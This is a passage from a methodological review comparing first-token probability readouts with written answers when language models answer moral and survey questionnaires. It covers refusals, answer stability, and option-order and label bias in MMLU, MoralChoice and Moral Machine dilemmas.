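Some of the refusals are reasonable because the questions don't apply to a language model. Wang and colleagues tried to remove questions about the respondent's own life, but some of their sample replies are to questions about why the respondent owns a gun and how likely they are to move to a different community. The model answered the gun question by saying that hunting was a major reason, which is arguably worse than refusing.

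The clearest case is the "moral scenarios" section of MMLU, which asks whether people in short stories did something clearly wrong. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions, so its written answers scored zero. The first-token readout still produced an accuracy score, because one of the four answer letters always has the highest probability. Someone who saw only that score would wrongly think the model had answered the questions.

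This is the closest either study comes to a moral questionnaire. It shows that a model can have a first-token answer to every question without giving a written answer to any of them, but a different model might answer every item on the MFQ in writing.

### Are written answers more stable?

If a model has a definite view, shuffling the options should not change it. Wang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is lower when the ten answers to a question agree more. For answers a, each given in a share P(a) of the runs, the formula in *Look at the Text* is:

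H = −Σ P(a) × log₂ P(a)

Ten identical answers give 0, and a five-five split between two options gives 1. The average entropies on the opinion questions were as follows, with the first-token figure before the slash and the written answers after it:

| Model | Low instruction | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 / 0.41 | 0.94 / 0.38 | 0.85 / 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 / 0.43 | 0.95 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.44 |
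| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.63 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that written answers are more consistent than first-token answers in five of the six models. This somewhat overstates the results. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two are tied under two of these instructions and nearly tied under the third. For Llama 2 70B, the advantage of written answers almost disappears when the prompt asks for a letter. For Mixtral, first-token answers are more consistent under every instruction.

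The gaps are largest for the two smaller Llama models, but refusals make those gaps harder to interpret. A model that refuses a question in all ten orders has an entropy of 0 on it, so it looks perfectly consistent even though it expressed no opinion. Suppose Llama 2 7B always refused the same half of the questions. Its average entropy on the other half would be double the figure in the table, rising to 0.82, 0.76 and 0.88 under the three instructions. Its written answers would still be more consistent than the first-token average under the low and medium instructions, though by much less, and slightly less consistent under the high one.

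This check is rough because the model may have refused some questions in one order and answered them in another, which would raise the entropy, and because the first-token averages still cover all the questions. A proper test would compare the two readouts only on questions the model answered every time.

The same problem is clearest in the moral scenarios section. *Look at the Text* measures selection bias, the pull towards a particular option letter, by how much a model's accuracy varies with the letter of the correct answer. Llama 2 7B's written answers had an accuracy of zero for every letter, so its measured bias was zero, as it would be for any model that refused every question.

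The results for Gemma 7B, one of the four models in *Look at the Text*, are better evidence that written answers are stable. When the researchers shuffled the options on MMLU, the model's written answers varied less than its first-token answers, with an entropy of 0.56 compared with 0.87. Refusals cannot explain much of this consistency, because the model rarely gave an answer outside the listed options. Its written answers were also more accurate, at 50.8% compared with 30.2% for first-token answers.

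The follow-up also scrambled letters, swapped words and added three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know"). For Gemma and the two Llama 2 models, written answers were steadier than first-token answers under all of these changes. Adding the extra options changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of questions. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two kinds of answer were about equally stable and disagreed on only 10.2% of questions.

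The researchers also tried PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it from the first-token probabilities. This correction does not help much if the model was going to write a sentence. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, where mismatch was above 50%, the corrected probabilities still had more selection bias than the written answers.

Results from written answers, however, depend on the parser used to classify them. *Look at the Text* trained classifiers on replies to the opinion questions and tested them on MMLU replies, where they usually lost only 1 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. But on Llama 2's MMLU replies with the three extra options, their accuracy fell to about 88%, compared with over 99% for classifiers trained on MMLU. A similar drop would be a problem in moral surveys, where it matters whether a model refused, said it did not know or chose an answer.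 *xFinder* (2024), a model trained to extract answers, has a separate label for replies with no valid answer.

### The case for probabilities

The probabilities of option letters, like those of the MFQ's digits, show how close a choice was, which a single written answer does not. Probabilities also suit base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and so might continue a survey question with another survey question. *Look at the Text* accepts that ranking the options was the appropriate method for these models, since their written output was often impossible to interpret.

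In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) argue more broadly that a question in a prompt tests both whether a model knows something and whether it can report it. For example, to find out whether a model knows English grammar, one can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask the model which word should come next. A model that does well on the first test may do badly on the second.

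Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found such a gap with sentence pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The base version of Mistral 7B gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability in 82% of pairs, while the best of four prompts reached 63%. The instruction-tuned version did better with the best prompt (84%) than by probability (73%). The other two model families did no better than chance on any prompt.

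Both studies defend using the probabilities of the sentences themselves. Neither supports first-token scoring of questionnaires, though readers could easily think they do. Their prompts mostly ask a question and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2", or "Yes" and "No", as the answer, just as first-token scoring does. Their argument fits better with Papadopoulou and colleagues' method of comparing "ethical" and "unethical" as continuations of a sentence.

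Cappelletti and colleagues' own figures provide a stronger defence, because they show that the ranking of option letters can be right even when the model would rarely start its reply with one. On the science test, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was an option letter for only 2.4% of questions, yet its highest-ranked letter was correct for 97.1%. The ranking is not always this accurate. Gemma 2 9B's highest-ranked letter was correct for 31.8% of the same questions, and for 98.3% after the researchers supplied the start of the reply. Researchers can check the ranking against the answer key on a science test, but a moral questionnaire has no key, so they have to compare the ranking with what the model writes.

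The uncertainty in the probabilities may not be trustworthy either. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the odds of a biased coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds, although the models could write the odds out correctly. They then asked models to reproduce how groups of people had answered surveys. GPT-4's option probabilities were further from the human answers (0.550, where 0 is a perfect match) than an even spread over the options was (0.363). The percentages it wrote out were much closer, at 0.229. *BehaviorBench* (2026) similarly reports that most general-purpose models describe a distribution of human answers more accurately than they reproduce it through repeated sampling.

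Imitating a population is a different task from answering for oneself, so the survey results do not show that a model's probabilities misrepresent its own leanings. The coin-flip result is more worrying because the correct probabilities were in the model's context.

Training for conversation can also leave little uncertainty to measure. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put an average of 99.5% of its probability on a single opening token when answering school mathematics problems. The base version spread its probability more widely. The model may behave differently on survey questions, but a distribution that narrow would give a researcher little more information than a single written answer.

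First-token probabilities can match written answers closely when the prompt is strict enough. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, asked four models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 59 countries. They told the models to reply with one letter and showed them three examples, all asking for 1 + 1, with the correct answer under a different letter each time. This avoided the bias towards C that Wang and colleagues had created with a single example. Jian and colleagues then compared the first-token probabilities with 100 sampled replies per prompt. The average similarity was 0.980, where 1 means identical distributions, and the lowest score for any model was 0.960.

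Some of this agreement is automatic, because one-letter replies sampled at temperature 1 can differ from the first-token probabilities only by chance. The result therefore mainly shows that the instruction and examples got the models to answer with a letter. Jian and colleagues limit their conclusion to surveys with fixed options. The comparison does not show what the same models would have written if the prompt had allowed them to decline.

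## Eight response methods compared on the same surveys

A first-token readout can miss what a model would have written, so researchers have looked for other ways to get a usable answer. Ahnert and colleagues tested eight methods on the same questions from four political surveys, collecting 32 million simulated answers. They gave the model a description of a survey respondent, asked it for that person's answer, and judged each method by how well it predicted real people's answers. This is a good test of whether a method can simulate voters, but a much weaker test of whether it can find a model's own default answer.

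### The surveys and the methods

Three of the surveys cover how people voted in the 2016 US presidential election (4,270 respondents, three options) and the German federal elections of 2017 (1,976 respondents, nine options) and 2025 (6,771 respondents, ten options). The fourth, which is the closest to a moral questionnaire, has seven questions about social and cultural change from a 2021 Pew survey, answered on a five-point scale. Ahnert and colleagues used 500 of its respondents.

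Each first-person description included details such as age, race, party and ideology. In the prompt, Ahnert and colleagues also told the model that it was a political scientist predicting responses. They ran eight open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the two Qwen models again with reasoning switched on, for a total of ten model configurations.

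Three of the methods use token probabilities. The plain first-token method adds up the probabilities of all first tokens that stand for the same option, such as "Tru" and "donald" for Donald Trump. The first-token restricted method allows only tokens that begin an option, so every option gets a probability. The answer prefix method adds the words "My answer is" and then reads the probabilities of the next token.

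The other five methods use the model's written answers. Restricted choice uses the short JSON template, and restricted reasoning uses the longer one with a field for reasoning. For a verbalised distribution, the model writes a probability for every option. The last two methods code free-text answers, one into a single option and the other into a distribution over the options.

### Predicting individual answers

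Ahnert and colleagues scored the predictions with the macro-averaged F1. For each option, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that option that were correct with the share of people choosing it whom the model predicted correctly. The average gives every option equal weight, so a small party counts as much as a large one. The table shows each method's estimated gain over the plain first-token readout, with the model and the answer scale held constant. Gains in brackets are not statistically significant. The last column shows how well a method's answers agreed across different versions of the scale.

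| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 | Agreement (kappa), 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token | – | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | 0.082 | 0.051 | (0.066) | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | (0.013) | 0.069 | (0.059) | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | 0.148 | 0.242 | 0.218 | (0.015) | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | 0.138 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.69 |
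| Verbalised distribution | 0.118 | 0.233 | 0.216 | (0.011) | 0.60 |
| Free text, one option | 0.127 | 0.215 | 0.184 | 0.037 | 0.76 |
| Free text, distribution | 0.114 | 0.212 | 0.177 | 0.018 | 0.69 |

Restricted choice had the largest gains on all three votes. The gains are measured from the first-token scores, which for Llama 3 8B were an estimated 0.34, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.11 on the four surveys. Randomly shuffling the real answers among the respondents would score about 1 divided by the number of options, or 0.33, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.20. The first-token readout was therefore about as good as shuffling on the US vote and worse on the other three surveys.

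Restricted choice raises the estimates for the votes to 0.49, 0.28 and 0.27, well above shuffling. On the attitude questions it reaches only 0.12, still below shuffling. The evidence for restricted choice therefore comes almost entirely from predicting votes, and it is weakest on the attitude questions, which most resemble a moral questionnaire.

The two simple repairs to the first-token readout helped little. Supplying the start of the reply had roughly tripled Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on Cappelletti and colleagues' science test, but here it produced a significant gain on only one survey and a small loss on another. Restricted choice cannot owe its success mainly to blocking other tokens, because first-token restricted also blocks them and gained much less. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that filling in a record is closer to the tasks developers use to train these models to follow instructions.

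Some of restricted choice's advantage comes from how Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers. They marked an answer as wrong if it matched none of the options. The methods based on token probabilities returned such answers more often, especially with the reasoning models, while restricted choice can hardly ever return one. But restricted choice was still about 1.5 standard deviations ahead of the first-token readout after they dropped every set-up with more than 10% invalid answers.

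### Agreement across versions of the scale

Each question came in four versions, with the options either spelled out or labelled with symbols such as A and B, and in either the original or the reversed order. Ahnert and colleagues measured agreement between the four answers with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two versions would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.27 means they agree 56% of the time, and a kappa of 0.74 means they agree 84% of the time. For the largest models, then, the first-token readout was much less consistent between versions than restricted choice or free text coded into one option.

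Model size mattered as much as the method. The kappa for restricted choice was 0.49 in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.18 in models with 1 to 3 billion. Among the smallest models, the first-token readout had the highest kappa of any method, 0.34, although its predictions were poor.

### Does it help to reason first?

Written reasoning did not consistently improve results. Restricted reasoning did slightly worse than restricted choice on every vote but better on the attitude questions. Switching on reasoning in Qwen 3 32B had a similar effect. Its estimated score fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on the votes and rose by 0.04 on the attitude questions. The gain on the attitude questions is small and comes from 500 respondents, so it is only a weak reason to expect reasoning to help on a moral questionnaire. Reasoning also takes far more computing time.

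Libovický (2026) is more favourable to reasoning, and in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* recommends asking for a justification before the answer and sampling many replies. Libovický gave World Values Survey questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With sampling, the justification brought three of the models closer to the average American's answers. The mean squared difference fell from 0.041 to 0.022 for a Mistral model, but rose from 0.059 to 0.125 for EuroLLM, the fourth model. With greedy decoding, the justification doubled the Mistral model's distance from the American average, from 0.094 to 0.188.

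The best set-up also depended on the measure. Libovický compared how answers to different questions correlated in models and in people. The Mistral set-up whose average answers were closest to people's did badly on this measure. Its correlations were at a distance of 1.62 from the American ones, while those of any two countries in the study were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart.

Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, found that reasoning usually made predictions worse. They asked models whether real shoppers would act on an offer, for example by using a coupon. In most of the tests, they took the probability of "YES" either immediately or after the model had written a short rationale. The immediate answer ranked shoppers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 points of AUC (the chance that a shopper who acted gets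 a higher score than one who did not). The gaps were largest for models trained on customer data or simulated customers. For the model without this training, the gap was small, and on one task the ranking was better after the rationale.

This is a success for a first-token readout, but it does not contradict Ahnert and colleagues. The F1 score depends only on which option gets the highest probability, while AUC measures how well the probabilities rank people. A readout can rank the shoppers perfectly even if it gives every one of them a probability of "YES" below one half and so predicts that nobody will act.

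### Predicting how a group answers

Researchers often need the spread of answers in a group rather than each person's answer. Ahnert and colleagues found that verbalised distributions were the best choice overall for predicting this spread. They measured the error on the votes with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares. Compared with the first-token readout, verbalised distributions reduced this error by 0.22 and 0.30 on the two German votes, but the reduction on the US vote was not significant.

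The ranking of the other methods changes on the attitude questions. Kreutner and colleagues, whose software produced these answers, compared the methods with restricted choice on all four surveys. On the attitude questions, the distance was 0.168 lower for verbalised distributions than for restricted choice, and 0.049 lower for the first-token readout. The second result is an exception to the advice of Ahnert and colleagues, who advise against token probabilities and suggest trying restricted methods first. One possible reason is that restricted choice records a single option per person. If a model assigns every moderate a 60% chance of picking the middle option, greedy restricted choice returns a group in which all moderates pick it.

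Repeated sampling can lose variety too. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B named 35 air travel destinations when asked once for a distribution, but only two when asked 300 times for one destination. The longer list is more useful for simulating travellers, but it isn't necessarily accurate and may not match what the model would recommend if someone asked where to go.

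### Predicting people is not reading the model

In Ahnert and colleagues' study, the correct answer to each question was the one a real person had already given. A method did well if it got the model to use its knowledge of voters. A model that predicts a conservative Texan voted for Trump shows some knowledge of conservative Texans, but it could make the same prediction whatever answer it would give when asked for its own view of Trump.

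Blocking refusals can only help when the task is to predict the answers of people who all chose an option. When the task is to find a model's default answer, blocking refusals hides that answer if the model would decline. Ahnert and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that their results apply to studies of model alignment.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, used a task closer to a moral questionnaire. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, translated them into seven other languages, and by default gave the models no persona. Each model judged the restriction on a scale from 1 ("strongly reject") to 5 ("strongly endorse"). The researchers measured these judgments in two ways. In the first, they rescaled the probabilities of the five digits, or sampled ten answers where they could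 not get probabilities. In the second, the model wrote a paragraph and GPT-4.1 assigned it a number.

In every language, the numerical scale and the written answers gave similar results for Qwen 2.5 72B and very different ones for Llama 3.3 70B. The choice of readout also affected how the models compared with four human annotators, who judged 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from the annotators on the scale, but nine of eleven did in their written answers, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more often than the annotators did.

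The comparison is small, with only four people and 20 scenarios, and the coding of the paragraphs was imprecise. Two people who coded a sample of 100 gave the same number 56% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Still, this direct comparison on a moral topic suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) found similar variation in ratings of general statements about groups. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of items, while OLMo did so for as few as 58%.

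### Steadiness under small changes

Shen and colleagues used a test that needs no human answers. They put 206 World Values Survey questions to models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz families and read the answers from first-token probabilities, the perplexity of each option's full text, and ten sampled replies. They then checked whether each method gave the same result after changes that should not affect it.

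They used three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, the same instruction with the reply already started ("Certainly! I would select option"), and one with a worked example about which animal lives in the water. Separately, they reversed the option labels and replaced the letters with other symbols, such as digits. They measured the mismatch rate and also the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two whole distributions P and Q by way of their average, M:

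divergence = ½ Σ P(k) × log₂(P(k) ÷ M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) × log₂(Q(k) ÷ M(k))

Identical distributions have a divergence of 0, and distributions with no option in common have a divergence of 1. Shen and colleagues use "divergence" and "distance" interchangeably, although the distance is normally the square root of the divergence, so their figures are safer for comparing models than for judging absolute size. These are the results for the first-token readout when the prompt style changed, before and after a correction for the model's preference for particular labels:

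| Model (instruction-tuned) | Mismatch rate | After correction | Divergence | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.139 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.217 | 0.175 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.335 | 0.222 | 0.289 | 0.218 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.574 | 0.403 | 0.310 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.599 | 0.270 | 0.473 | 0.268 |

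Changing the prompt style altered Llama 3.1 8B's answers to about six in ten questions and Qwen 2.5 72B's answers to about one in seven. The correction helped the smaller models most, but more than half of the models tested still had mismatch rates above 20%.

The whole-sequence readout was the most stable of the three methods, both when the prompt style changed and when the labels changed. It had the lowest divergence for every model across prompt styles. Sampled replies were no more stable than first-token answers across prompt styles, but for the Llama and Qwen models they were more stable when the labels changed.

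Part of the whole-sequence readout's advantage may come from its formula. Suppose each of two options has five tokens, a letter followed by four tokens that are certain once the model has written the letter. If the letters have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the inverse perplexities are 0.98 and 0.63, which rescale to shares of 0.61 and 0.39. If a new prompt swaps the letters' probabilities, the answer flips under both readouts, but the divergence between the old and new shares is 0.53 for the first-token readout and only 0.03 for the whole-sequence readout. This may help explain why the whole-sequence readout had a lower divergence for every model but a lower mismatch rate for only some of them.

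### A perfectly steady readout can be useless

Shen and colleagues give the extreme example of a readout that assigns equal probability to every option, whatever the question. It would be perfectly robust, because changing the prompt could not affect it, but it would reveal nothing about the model.

Falcon's results come close to this. After the correction, its divergence was only 0.037, the lowest in the table, but its answer changed on 40% of questions. This can happen only if the options are usually almost tied, so that a tiny shift changes the answer. Falcon would look like the model with the most settled values if it were judged by divergence alone.

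Shen and colleagues therefore also tested whether the readouts carried any information. First they named a country in the prompt and checked whether the answers moved towards those of its real population. The first-token readout moved the most for most models. For some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the sampled replies hardly moved. This test has the same limitation as Ahnert and colleagues' study, because it scores a readout by how well the model imitates other people.

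Shen and colleagues' second test is more relevant to a model's own values. For each survey question, they wrote everyday situations in which people with different values would act differently. For the question about the importance of family, a character's spouse suggests that the spouse's elderly parents move in, and the character either prepares a room or looks for an assisted living facility. The models rated each action, and the researchers compared these ratings with the survey answers. Most correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4, and some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. No response method was consistently the best. The ratings are also answers to a prompt, so even a high correlation would not have shown how a model behaves when it has to act.

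### Why the rankings differ

Ahnert and colleagues' results favour restricted choice, and Shen and colleagues' results favour the whole-sequence readout, but neither study tested the method that did best in the other. They also measured different things, and a method can predict voters well without being stable across prompts, or the reverse. The models differed too, and both studies found that larger models were more stable, so a ranking based on models with 7 billion parameters may not hold for the much larger ones that most people use.

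The treatment of invalid answers can by itself change a ranking. Suppose a model refuses every question under every prompt. Ahnert and colleagues would count all its answers as wrong. Shen and colleagues would split each refusal equally among the options, giving equal probabilities and a divergence of 0, as in their own example of a useless readout. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, would record the answers as missing and report no result.

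Chetvergov and colleagues also question whether the response methods measure the same thing. They gave models 5,144 situations, including MoralChoice's ambiguous dilemmas, and asked them to rate possible responses one at a time, to choose between two, and to answer freely. They then ranked ten basic values, such as security and achievement, by how strongly each kind of answer expressed them. For the 17 model set-ups with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers.

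Some of that gap may come from the software that inferred values from the free text, because different scoring programs often disagreed about the same answers. The free answers correlated even more weakly with a standard 40-item values questionnaire. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a median correlation of 0.04 from the same study, based on 14 set-ups. Differences in content may also explain part of that result, because the questionnaire describes people and the free answers deal with specific situations.

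## Option letters and order in two-option moral choices

The order in which a prompt lists options can change a model's answer, and so can the letters or numbers that most prompts use to label them. These effects are easiest to measure in two-option dilemmas, because a researcher can easily test both possible orders.

### Six ways to ask one question

Scherrer and colleagues designed MoralChoice with this problem in mind. They put each scenario, clear-cut or ambiguous, to the models in six question forms, made up of three wordings with the two actions in either order. The "A/B" wording labels the actions (A) and (B) and asks for a letter. "Repeat" lists the actions without letters and asks the model to copy out the one it would take. "Compare" asks whether the model prefers one action over the other, so a tendency to favor "yes" or "no" may affect the answer.

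The models gave five replies to each form of a clear-cut scenario and ten to each form of an ambiguous one, all at temperature 1. To map each reply to one of the two actions, the software looked first for an exact match with the requested answer, then for variants seen in early tests, and finally for matching word stems. The estimated action likelihood under each form is the share of valid replies that favour the action.

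The marginal action likelihood is the average over all forms. With Z for the number of forms:

marginal likelihood of action 1 = Σ p(action 1 | form z) ÷ Z

Scherrer and colleagues chose to weight the six question forms equally, and only two of the forms contain letters. Suppose a model always picks (A) when the options have letters but otherwise picks action 1 in 90% of replies. Its score for action 1 is (1 + 0 + 4 × 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.77, but it would be 0.50 with only the A/B wording. The researchers accept that different weights can lead to different conclusions and that it is hard to know how a typical user would phrase such a question.

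They add two measures to help interpret the average. One uses H(z), the entropy of the answers to form z. The other compares the likelihood of each action a under a form with its marginal likelihood, m(a):

average entropy = Σ H(z) ÷ Z

consistency = 1 − Σ KL(z) ÷ Z, where KL(z) = Σ p(a | z) × log₂(p(a | z) ÷ m(a))

Average entropy is high when the model is undecided within each form, and consistency is low when its answers differ between forms. Together they account for all the uncertainty in the marginal likelihood, whose entropy equals the average entropy plus (1 − consistency).

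### What an average near one half can mean

In an invented scenario that uses only the A/B wording, a model chooses action 1 with probability 0.8 when it is labeled A and 0.3 when it is labeled B. A researcher who ran only the first order would report a strong preference for action 1, while one who ran only the second would report a fairly strong preference for action 2. The average probability of choosing action 1 is 0.55, which is close to a tie.

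Other models can end up in nearly the same place for different reasons:

| Model | Action 1 as A | Action 1 as B | Average | Average entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Indifferent between the actions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Never gives a valid answer | 0.50 (filled in) | 0.50 (filled in) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

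The last row follows from a rule in MoralChoice. If a model gives no valid reply to a form, Scherrer and colleagues enter 0.5 for that form. The rule probably had little effect on most of their results, because they told the models not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot", and invalid answers were about 1% for most models. A few models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's PaLM 2, refused more often on the ambiguous scenarios.

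Averaging over both orders cancels the effect of the letters when that effect is equal and opposite. If the letter A adds 0.25 to the probability of whichever action carries it, and the letter B subtracts 0.25, the average is the probability the model would have given without the letters. Averaging does not make the model's answers steadier. The effects also may not be equal and opposite in practice. A strong preference for one letter can push an action's probability so close to 1 in one order and 0 in the other that the average shows little of the model's underlying preference.

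An average near 0 or 1 is much easier to interpret. If two orders average 0.95, neither can be below 0.90, so the model must have chosen the same action in both.

On the clear-cut scenarios, most models chose the commonsense action, but six small ones had averages that suggested uncertainty. The extra measures showed that these averages had two different causes. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 were fairly certain within each form but changed their answers between forms. Google's smallest Flan-T5 model and two small BLOOMZ models were consistent across forms but uncertain within each one.

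With so few replies per form, both measures are rough. A model that is exactly indifferent has a true entropy of 1, but five replies cannot split evenly, and the entropy calculated from them would average about 0.83, or 0.92 with ten replies. The same chance variation makes a model look slightly less consistent than it is.

On the ambiguous scenarios, most models split almost evenly between the two actions, but seven, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models, typically split about 80 to 20. Those four also tended to favor the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between any two of them. A shared bias toward a letter or position could not have produced this agreement, because each action appeared equally often in each place.

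### When a preference for "Case 1" looks like a moral preference

If a study doesn't balance the two orders of the options, a model's habit of picking one label can look like a moral principle. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this problem in an earlier study by Takemoto. Takemoto used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a public experiment about what self-driving cars should do when an accident is unavoidable. In one dilemma, the car's brakes fail. It can drive on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The model has to say whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" is better.

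Takemoto used tens of thousands of such choices to calculate how much each feature of the characters, such as age or sex, changed their chance of survival. Most models appeared to favour humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do.

Oh and Demberg first repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B on 50,000 dilemmas and got almost identical results. Then they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences reversed on almost every feature.

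A model that always picks (B) can still appear to have moral preferences. Oh and Demberg traced this to the program that generated the dilemmas, which did not balance the order of the options. Case 1 spared the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 dilemmas (75%) that pitted a larger group against a smaller one. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore seem to prefer saving more lives, and one that always chose the second option would seem to prefer saving fewer. Case 1 also spared the pets in 75% of the dilemmas that set pets against humans, so always choosing it would look like a preference for animals. In all 24,831 dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, Case 1 spared the same side.

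They then generated a balanced set and ran it on eight models. Two versions of OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of dilemmas, and most of their measured moral preferences were correctly close to zero. Larger models showed clearer preferences, but these often differed from those in the earlier study. GPT-4 still chose Case 2 in 59% of dilemmas and Case 1 in 33%, with the rest invalid, although a balanced set gives no reason to favour either.

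### Two kinds of bias

A model may be biased toward an option because of where it appears in the prompt (position bias) or because of the symbol that labels it (label bias). In an ordinary prompt the two cannot be told apart, because the first option is also option A. MoralChoice swaps the two actions and leaves the letters in alphabetical order, which cancels both biases but cannot show which one affected the answers.

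Oh and Demberg also tried the less natural change. They kept the two outcomes in the same order and swapped only the labels, so that "Case 2" came before "Case 1". The top three rows of this table show how often an idealised respondent would switch to the other outcome. The rest give the percentage of valid answers that changed in their experiment:

| Respondent | Labels swapped | Outcomes swapped | Labels changed to (A) and (B) |
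|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by content | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the first option | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always takes "Case 1" | 100 | 100 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0 | 78.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.7 | 19.3 | 19.8 |

Oh and Demberg interpret Mistral's results as a preference for one label. The description of the experiment suggests that the figures count changes in the chosen outcome. If so, they fit a position bias better, because Mistral usually kept the same outcome when the labels changed and switched outcomes when the order changed.

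Llama 3.1 70B fits neither pattern. The swapped labels disrupted its answers most, and Oh and Demberg suspect this is because models rarely see a list that starts with "Case 2". When they gave the model easy questions in which one option killed people and the other spared them, its accuracy was 97.7% with (A) printed first and 79.2% with (B) printed first.

The models answered at temperature 0.6, so some of the changes in the table would have occurred even if Oh and Demberg had repeated the same prompt. They do not report how many. As a rough guide, a trivial edit, adding two vertical bars between sections of the prompt, changed 10.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, about half as many as the switch to (A) and (B). That model gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt for 12.6% of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B for 1.3%, and the two other models for almost none.

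### Inability or indifference?

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot carry out complex moral reasoning. They point out that the larger models did well on the easy questions, so the format was not the obstacle. When the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare lives 99.7% of the time. Llama 2 7B did so 90.9% of the time with those labels but only 53.0% with (A) and (B), which is close to guessing. We can therefore learn almost nothing from its answers to the harder dilemmas in the (A) and (B) format.

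The larger model may also change sides for trivial reasons because it has no preference in some dilemmas, such as between saving a man and saving a woman. Oh and Demberg's breakdown supports this. For each feature, they took about 1,000 dilemmas in which the two sides differed only in that feature, and checked whether three prompts gave the same answer: the original, one with the outcomes swapped, and one with the outcomes swapped and (A)/(B) labels. If the answers were random, the three would fail to all match 75% of the time.

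For Llama 3.1 70B, the three answers disagreed in 4% of dilemmas about humans and pets, 16% of those about larger and smaller groups, 76% of those about men and women, and 78% of those about fit and less fit people. The model seems to have settled preferences on the first two subjects and to choose at random on the others. Many people would think it right to choose randomly between a man and a woman. But even the three answers about humans and pets disagreed 54% of the time when Oh and Demberg swapped the labels instead of the outcomes.

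They also argue that current models should ideally decline such dilemmas. Llama 2 13B declined most of them, and they excluded it from the analysis because it gave too few valid answers.

### Separating the letter from the place

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, were the first to carefully separate bias toward an option's letter from bias toward its position. They tested 20 models on exam questions, which have correct answers. The combined effect of the two biases could be large. Moving every correct answer to option A raised the accuracy of the first-generation Llama 30B from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them to D lowered it to 41.2%.

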